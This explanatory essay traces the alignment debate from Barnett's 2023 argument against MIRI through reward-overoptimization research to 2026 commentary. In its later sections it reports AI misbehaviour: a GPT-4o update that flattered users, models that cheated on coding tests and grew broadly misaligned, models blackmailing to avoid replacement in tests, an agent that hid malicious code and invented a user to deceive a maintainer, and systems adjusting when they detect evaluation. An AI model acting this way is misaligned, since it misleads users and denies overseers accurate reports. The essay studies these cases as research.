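By 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Readers began to ask whether this should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful, since they had warned for years that nobody knew how to tell a machine what people value. Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019, argued in October 2023 that it should.

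### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed three people at MIRI: Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. The argument has five steps:

1. In writings up to about 2017, they held that it would be hard to specify human values in usable form. By this Barnett meant an explicit function that developers can consult and that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would.
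2. They treated this as a separate difficulty from getting an AI to care about what the function rates highly.
3. GPT-4 judges ordinary moral cases much as people do, reports its judgments when asked, and usually does what a user means and not just what the user literally said.
4. Developers will soon be able to ask a model of this kind whether an outcome is good, and use the answers as the function.
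5. Therefore, as he put it in the comments on his post, "outer alignment seems easier than many expected".

Barnett left the term "outer alignment" out of the post because he did not want to argue about whether it fitted exactly. In the comments, he first wrote that solving specification would arguably solve outer alignment, then changed this to "a large part of" outer alignment.

He did not think that alignment as a whole was solved, or that GPT-4 cared about human values. He wrote that even specification was not completely solved. In one comment he said that inner alignment seemed to be the hard part, which would make specification the easier problem. In another he said he was uncertain whether inner alignment was difficult, because there was little strong evidence either way.

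### Evidence of a different kind

The experiments of 2017 to 2022 had tested learned rewards and the systems trained on them, whereas Barnett's evidence was what a language model understands and will report. He cited no test of GPT-4's moral judgment and relied on people's experience of using it, though he offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

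This evidence is less informative about human feedback than the earlier results were, because a model may know what people value mainly from reading so much of what they wrote. One commenter credited the good behavior of such models largely to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to produce human-like text for human-like reasons.

Another commenter pointed out that Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should have contained everything that model had learned. But their reward model gave high scores to summaries ending in "pls halp". A network can contain the knowledge needed to recognize bad writing and still produce a score that doesn't reflect that knowledge. GPT-4 had learned far more than the 2020 models, which may have narrowed the gap between a model's knowledge and its scores, but Barnett assumes in his fourth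 step that this gap is small.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was in shaping what it prefers. The table-cleaning robot, for example, could predict perfectly that its owner would object to a cloth thrown over the mess and still throw the cloth, because its goal is a camera image with no crumbs in it.

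Bensinger wrote that he expected preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably also reason badly about chemistry and economics, so training for general ability tends to correct it. But an AI can predict the stars just as well without caring about people.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers decide which errors training penalizes. If half the training examples reward acting well, a wrong preference is penalized as much as a false belief. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI trained to make as much diamond as possible. If it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds will help, it does everything that training rewards, and nothing corrects its goal. This example, which is close to deceptive alignment, shows that such a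 system is possible, but not that training would produce one.

Other commenters doubted that predicting human preferences could be clearly distinguished from having them in current models. One asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 only predicted them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly, meaning that they have no competing goals, generalize correctly, and stay that way under much more optimization.

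Barnett complained that all three MIRI researchers had answered a claim he had not made. He had agreed in his post that MIRI never expected AI to fail to understand human values. He argued that a system which merely understands them might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives usable answers. He admitted that he had added his clearest paragraph on this after posting, but he had already written in the version they answered that he did not mean passive understanding. Once Bensinger saw the distinction, he replied that MIRI had never considered a function that gives such answers an important part of the problem.

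### Why complexity was supposed to matter

Yudkowsky had stressed how complicated human values are. He explained that this matters even if a superintelligence would understand them, because developers still have to get those values into the AI's preferences by some unreliable method, and the more complicated the values are, the more there is to get wrong.

Barnett thought GPT-4 weakened this step. In his view, developers now need the AI to care about only one function, which they can specify with the short instruction "ask this model what is good", instead of getting all of human value into the AI.

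Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is short too, and that nobody thinks it makes alignment easier. One reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks context and is less intelligent than the system asking for advice, while a language model could be built into that system and share its knowledge. These differences make the model a more convenient adviser, but they don't give the system a reason to take the advice.

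In a later discussion, one participant questioned how much complexity matters to the argument. A 20-bit description of a goal is one of about a million descriptions of that length, so a goal picked at random has almost no chance of being the right one. At 40 bits the odds fall to about one in a trillion, but they were already hopeless at 20. Complexity therefore makes little difference if developers cannot aim at any goal. It matters most if they have enough control to instill a simple goal but not a complicated one, and Barnett's short instruction would help most in that case.

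### What the older texts support

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's center. The building explodes and throws her out. The user wanted her alive and unhurt but specified only her distance from the center.

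In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay had never been about what an AI could predict or understand. That is correct, since the Pump is not an AI and understands nothing, but it also means the essay cannot illustrate a machine that knows what people want and doesn't care. The Pump carries out its instructions exactly, and the instructions are bad, which is the problem researchers now call outer alignment. Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that a safe genie must share the wisher's values. MIRI's defenders took this to mean that the issue was always whether an AI would care about those values, while Barnett took it to require both a correct specification and a system that pursues it.

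The exchange with Hibbard over smiling faces also fits both accounts. In Yudkowsky's objection, the AI produces microscopic smiles because labeled pictures failed to convey the right concept. In conversation, GPT-4 would not mistake such a smile for happiness, so learning from broad data has worked better than the example suggests. But Yudkowsky also remarked, in writing about Hibbard, that calling something "stupid" can just mean that it ranks low in one's preferences. On this reading, the AI could know that its makers didn't mean tiny smiles and still produce them, because its goal had come from the labels.

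Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* partly supports each side. An early version opened by warning that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which supports Barnett. In 2023 Soares defended himself with the abstract of another version, which warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Barnett also quoted the 2016 paper as saying that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

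A talk Soares gave in 2017 is better evidence for Barnett. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way to learn values and in connecting the AI's search to the result.

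Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, said it was meant to expose a gap in theory. If the broom gets one point when the cauldron is full and none otherwise, it always has a reason to fetch more water. After one trip it may be 99 percent sure that the cauldron is full, but another trip might make it 99.9 percent sure. Nobody had a simple formula that an AI could maximize to fill the cauldron without doing serious harm. GPT-4 does not supply one, because it does ordinary tasks without maximizing any such formula. One commenter replied that MIRI had used the example to argue that nobody could direct a general AI to do simple chores safely, which people were now doing every day.

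Some texts did suggest that an AI would lack knowledge. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction, warned that a mind not evolved with humans "won't share our common sense" and "wouldn't know what not to do". Someone asking it for a cake would have to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. This shows that later readers did not invent the interpretation that MIRI now rejects, though it doesn't prove what Yudkowsky, Soares or Bensinger believed.

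Barnett's historical case is strongest on timing. In an earlier essay about how a genie may know what you want and not care, Bensinger had argued that programmers must write an AI's goals before it is intelligent enough to understand human values. The programmers' imperfect understanding would then keep directing the AI even after it could understand those values fully. This argument depends on AI gaining a useful understanding of human values too late to help, but GPT-4 had one while still far from superintelligent. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early, but he denied that it solved a major part of alignment.

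### Searching for what the judge gets wrong

Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether the plan was to have a future model grade outcomes, train a more capable agent on the grades, and assume that somebody had solved inner alignment. Barnett said that was basically the plan, and that the general strategy had a better than even chance of working.

One commenter thought this plan would fail because language models have adversarial examples, which are inputs that they badly misjudge. An agent searching for the highest grade would look for these inputs. The commenter added that people are similarly vulnerable, for example to drugs and brainwashing. A judge that is right about every ordinary case can therefore still be a poor source of reward.

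A related forum discussion used models of human faces as an example. A model can learn faces so well that it leaves out nothing important, but a search may still find images that it wrongly classifies as faces. Barnett's evidence bears on how completely a model has learned human values, but a reward also needs to be robust to this kind of search.

Soares made a similar objection without relying on adversarial examples. GPT-4 knows that someone should call for help if Alice is in labor and the car has a flat tire. He argued that the hard part is singling out something that remains worth having when a superintelligence optimizes for it. He thought ordinary people could not do this directly either, so matching their answers to moral dilemmas was not enough.

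Barnett called this standard unreasonable. Yudkowsky had written that he worried about an AI that kills everyone, not about getting its goals perfect. Barnett asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike powers would destroy the world. Vaniver, another commenter, answered "probably yes", arguing that being a good neighbor does not make someone a good judge or general, and that people have hardly any experience of what it takes to be a good "god-emperor".

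Barnett used two standards in his post. He defined the problem as finding a function "that can be optimized safely", but he called a solution adequate if it was about as good as human judgment. A function can easily meet the second standard and fail the first. He conceded in the comments that optimizing a human-level specification to the extreme might produce strange faults, so developers would still need scalable oversight. He hoped millions of aligned AI systems of about human ability would help provide it. He was therefore making an adequacy claim, extended from summaries and customer requests to everyday morality, rather than the solution claim.

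Developers could also use the language model itself as the agent, without a separate judge, so that no second system would be searching for its mistakes. The commenter who raised adversarial examples thought this might be safe as long as the model's ability came mainly from imitating people, but less safe as reinforcement learning contributed more. On that view, GPT-4's good behavior is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone had found a reward that is safe to maximize.

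### Whether the two problems come apart

Lauro Langosco, who had worked on the CoinRun experiments, asked for one way the whole alignment problem had become easier now that GPT-4 could report on human values. Developers could always have specified values by pointing to a person and saying "whatever she would approve of". If that kind of specification counts as success, Langosco argued, then outer alignment is almost trivial and solving it does little good.

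Kokotajlo questioned the other half of the division. An agent trained on a model's grades might learn to seek high grades by any means, to seek what the model would grade highly if it were working normally, or to do what is good for people. Barnett said that the second would be enough. Kokotajlo then imagined the agent reading a paper that contained a harmful text that the grading model, working normally, scores highest. The agent would have a reason to produce that text even though nobody had tampered with the grader. Barnett had assigned this part of the difficulty to inner alignment, but it comes from an error in the specification.

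In October 2024 Yudkowsky objected to the division itself. He wrote that other people had invented the terms long after his 2007 essay, and that he did not see a clear boundary between the two problems. He added that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist physically. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well.

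Barnett answered that he was using "outer alignment" only to describe a problem the essay clearly portrays. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the button. He thought evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that simpler tools could help people watch an AI and keep control of its reward. Leike made this argument in 2022, and GPT-4's answers to moral questions do not test it.

Soares, one of the researchers Barnett was criticizing, accepted the division and explicitly ranked the two problems. He had long held that the "lion's share" of alignment was getting a powerful AI to aim at anything at all, and he put picking something worth aiming at below 20 percent of the whole. He also thought that learning values would not be very hard if developers could reliably point an AI to the considered judgment of careful people. He based his ranking on how hard he thought the inner problem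 was, not on the results of human feedback.

### What would settle it, and who has moved

To win the historical argument, Barnett would need texts in which MIRI's researchers said that even a function with an ordinary person's judgment would be hard to obtain. The 2017 talk comes close. A passage he cited from the explanatory website Arbital only partly supports him. It described the central problem as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". Its author thought such a function would probably solve the whole problem, which contradicts Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered it important. But this function would have to do far more than GPT-4 does.

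On the technical question, Barnett would have to show that a model's judgments remain reliable when a capable system optimizes against them, or at least that they make some other part of alignment easier. Bensinger asked for concrete examples of how they could make another part easier, and one commenter suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that language ability opened new directions for research, but not that it solved the problem.

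MIRI's side would have to say what better models still won't be able to do. Barnett asked for a task in specifying values that people can do but models would not manage by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with indirect methods, such as having an AI work out what people would want after more thought. But he said this only tangentially tested the ability in question. Kovarik proposed a clearer test, which was to make language models that users cannot trick into ignoring their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

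None of the main participants has changed sides. A year later, Barnett stood by the content of the post but regretted its careless wording. He restated his point as a claim about behavior, that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend, unlike the rigidly literal machine in older thought experiments. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he had listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists.

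Yudkowsky thought language models were a small reason for hope, because developers might find a way to put human language at the center of an AI's thinking. He thought deep learning as a whole was a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see what its systems are thinking. He also thought developers should give a superintelligence goals such as having little impact on the world, but that the training text lacks such goals because people don't have them. A commenter replied that people do write about them. Bensinger conceded that MIRI had not been explicit enough about the importance of inner alignment, which may explain why so many readers thought specification was its main concern.

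A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But current models learn such concepts very early, and the essay argues that this makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models come to want. Evolution, by contrast, could not give early humans a desire for genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. If this argument is right, progress in models' understanding of human values also makes the inner problem somewhat easier, which neither Barnett's post nor MIRI's replies had claimed.

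## 2022 to 2026: how the claims fared as optimization grew stronger

A year before Barnett's critics warned about systems that search for a judge's mistakes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied the overoptimization that had spoiled some of the 2020 summaries, to find out how far a policy could raise a learned score before quality declined and what would delay the decline.

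### A reward model that stood in for people

Having people judge the outputs at every stage of every run would have cost too much, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

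The experiments used two optimization methods: reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. The amount of optimization was measured by d, the square root of the average log-ratio used in a KL penalty. For best-of-n, this average is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

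Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero. α describes how fast it rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d reaches 5. Halving β to 0.1 doubles both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

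The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones had a smaller β. A larger reward model therefore withstood more optimization and led to better answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The curves show that developers can make a learned reward withstand more optimization, as Ngo expected a month later. This result supports the adequacy claim. But every fitted curve eventually turns down, so a system could not safely maximize any of these proxy rewards.

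Gao and colleagues distinguished two causes of the gap between a proxy's score and true quality. The first is random noise. If the score is true quality plus noise, and both vary equally, each extra point of score brings on average only half a point of quality. Such noise makes optimization less useful but never harmful. They attributed the decline in quality mainly to the second cause, answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer ones were better may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

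Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting model, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh labels in k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stayed constant across rounds. This calculation gives some support to the 2017 view that continuing feedback protects a reward from exploitation.

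In this experiment, a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance, even though one might expect a more capable policy to exploit a proxy faster. But the researchers tried only those two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They cautioned that the trends might break down for systems that were.

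The gold model was also only a stand-in for human judgment. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a wordy definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, citing the simulated hand from 2017.

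### How much more feedback buys

If errors in the reward come from having too few comparisons, developers could collect more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much this helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 comparisons. The improvement in the gold score grew roughly as

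√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the average log-ratio, the square of Gao and colleagues' d. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Optimizing beyond log M gains nothing and risks overoptimization.

Leaving constants aside, the logarithm means that each additional unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. To double the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support, developers would need about a trillion.

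Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a simplified model in which comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, so the rule might not have held for them, but it fitted the experiments closely. This is discouraging for the solution claim, because keeping a learned reward reliable by adding comparisons would require exponentially more of them as optimization increased. The rule is less relevant to methods that improve the judgments themselves, such as debate.

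### Which limits better methods could fix

In 2023 Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems with RLHF into two kinds. A "tractable" problem is one that developers could reasonably address with better methods while still using RLHF. A "fundamental" one is so substantial that overcoming it would take a method that was no longer RLHF. They called the line between the two soft. Their survey lists 23 problems:

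| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People cannot judge difficult tasks well |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Training both networks together | 2 | 0 | None |

Careless labeling counts as a tractable problem, and so does the simulated hand, where evaluators lacked a good enough view. OpenAI had fixed both. The problem is fundamental when evaluators see everything and still get it wrong. The survey cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This finding weakens the adequacy claim, because summaries had been its strongest case in 2020.

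Comparisons can also mislead when the evaluator always picks the option that looks better. Suppose an evaluator always sees that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise thinks B is worth 0. The evaluator picks A in 60 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer A, even though the evaluator's own estimates average 4 for B and 1 for A.

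Eight of the survey's ten fundamental problems concern the feedback or the reward model, which is roughly the outer problem. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human feedback had left only the inner problem unsolved. The count does not show that outer alignment is harder than inner alignment, since one problem may matter more than several others together. The survey treats both reward hacking and learning wrong goals from correct rewards as limits that RLHF cannot overcome by itself.

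### The update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not isolate how much the new signal contributed.

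The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of early users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the early users had reacted well. By Sunday, April 27, the fault was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and restored the earlier version over the following day.

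If the evaluators are the users who tried the model, the reward tracked what they chose, but not what was good for them or what OpenAI's published rules for its models required. This is reward misspecification, which can occur without the model having a hidden goal. Whether the adequacy claim holds therefore depends on whose judgment counts and when they give it, as Ouyang and colleagues had warned when they named the particular group whose preferences InstructGPT had learned.

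The episode is weak evidence against correcting a reward along the way, because the fault in the answers was obvious to anyone and OpenAI noticed it within days.

### When cheating on code spread

In November 2025 Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. A model can, for example, make the tests pass without writing a working program. The models also became misaligned in other ways. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) described the misalignment as "egregious" and noted that it had arisen from the kind of training the company uses for its products.

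The first fault was that the reward gave points for cheating. That alone would explain the table-cleaning robot's behavior, but Anthropic's models also misbehaved in situations where they could earn no reward for coding. This second fault was a failure of generalization, as with the agent that ran past the coin, although that agent's reward had been correct.

In Hubinger's explanation, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from human text, and later training selects among them. Rewarding cheating may therefore strengthen a character who also does other bad things. The flawed reward had shaped the models' later goals, which were neither the intended goal nor the reward itself.

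A later experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to. *Shallow Beliefs* then tested "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable in this setting. Models trained this way scored about as well on alignment as models that had never cheated.

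The researchers also trained a model on invented documents so that it would believe cheating was compatible with being aligned. The model kept this belief even when they argued against it, but cheating still led to wider misalignment. As MIRI's side had argued about GPT-4, a model's statements about right and wrong can be a poor guide to how training has affected its behavior.

Developers could prevent this kind of failure by fixing the reward, or limit it by changing how the model interprets what it is rewarded for. The size of the inner problem therefore depends partly on mistakes in the outer one, which makes the comparative claim harder to state. Rewards for code usually come from automatic checks, whose flaws are not errors in people's comparisons, so these experiments do not directly test human feedback.

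### Hubinger's view in late 2025

In 2020, Hubinger ranked inner alignment as a bigger problem than outer alignment, but Hubinger's 2025 essay doesn't rank them. Hubinger thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones, because of both outer and inner alignment problems.

He now described outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than oneself. He wrote that developers had not really faced this problem yet, because people could still read and check what a model had done. They had faced inner misalignment, but only in an easy form, because the misaligned models found so far had shown signs of it, often by writing out their bad reasons in plain text.

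Most of the essay is about inner alignment. Hubinger had listed three ways it could go catastrophically wrong in early 2024 and put a probability on each:

- *Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself.* He had given this 5 to 10 percent and now gave it 1 to 5.
- *Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned character.* He had given this 10 to 15 percent. It was the main inner problem developers had faced in practice.
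- *Training on long tasks in the real world produces a system with long-term goals of its own.* He had given this 20 to 25 percent and still considered it the most worrying. Developers had hardly begun such training.

Hubinger gave no figure for outer failures, so it is unclear from these numbers which problem he thought was larger. The third route also starts with the reward. A company that trains an AI to run a business over several years rewards it for gathering money and influence, and Hubinger expected such training to favor systems that seek power and hide that they do.

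His 2020 ranking depended on amplification and debate working. Five years later he listed scalable oversight among the things researchers still needed, and wrote that models might now be capable enough to get such methods "off the ground". The progress on outer alignment that he had counted in 2020 still consisted mostly of proposals.

### What made other researchers more hopeful

Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, was more hopeful in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he recalled being nervous early in 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning often lied or hacked their tests. Anthropic measures such behavior by having one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved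 too. Leike called the measure very imperfect but the best available.

Simple remedies had worked better than Leike feared. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at behavior like blackmailing people to avoid replacement, its models almost entirely stopped doing it, at least in tests. This supports the adequacy claim for current models, which are under much stronger optimization than those of 2022. Human comparisons were only one of the methods that produced this result.

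Leike did not extend the conclusion to models more capable than people. Researchers were still working "on easy mode", he wrote, because they could read and understand what their models produced. Anthropic had worked for much of 2025 on how to oversee hard tasks without clear right answers, and had made little progress. In 2022 Leike had relied on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than doing it, which matters most for these tasks. The plan was still to build a system good enough to do alignment research and have it work on the harder problem.

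Others became more optimistic for reasons that had little to do with learned rewards. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. His two main reasons were that models pick up an understanding of human values from human text and that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. The researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

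Garriga-Alonso argued that no single new model would be powerful enough to take over. In a forum discussion of his essay, Hubinger replied that a misaligned model would not need that much power, because if developers used it to help design the next model, it could pass its goals on to a more capable successor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that many things would fail once models far exceeded human ability. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise judged that models were becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

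### Is the inner problem the solved half?

A few people reversed the comparative claim. In a 2025 forum thread, one participant argued that developers could avoid most of the inner alignment problem by not using reinforcement learning to align models. They would instead label good and bad behavior in the training text, then ask the model for the good kind. A model trained to imitate good behavior is not trained to maximize a score, so it would be less likely to exploit a flaw in the ratings.

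Somebody still has to label the behavior correctly, so the proposal moves the difficulty to outer alignment. One critic in the thread said that companies want AI that can invent a new kind of business and run it for years, and that nobody has labeled examples of plans no one has thought of. Another thought that a model might learn to flatter people from labeled text as easily as from rewards. Leading developers do not rely on this training method alone, and the thread offered no test of it on highly capable systems.

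A forum exchange from 2025 also gives a little evidence of where researchers' attention had gone. A researcher who expects future AI to work more like a brain said that a recent post had stressed outer alignment because people who work on language models were already thinking about inner alignment. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't explain why those people were interested in inner alignment. The researcher considered both problems real and expected methods like RLHF to fail.

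### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military.

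Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They objected that training rewards a system for a high score rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended.

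Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and invented another user to argue on its behalf. The case shows that a system deceived a person to finish a task, but not whether training had rewarded such deception (a failure of outer alignment) or the agent had generalized badly from good rewards (a failure of inner alignment).

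*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another lecture that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what they infer the evaluator is looking for. If so, good test results are weaker evidence for any of the claims about learned rewards than they were in 2017, when the agents could not detect that they were being tested.

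The band-aid remark was consistent with Christiano's earlier view of the method. He had been writing about its dangers since 2018, but he now thought they might matter soon. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days after the lectures, Patel (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
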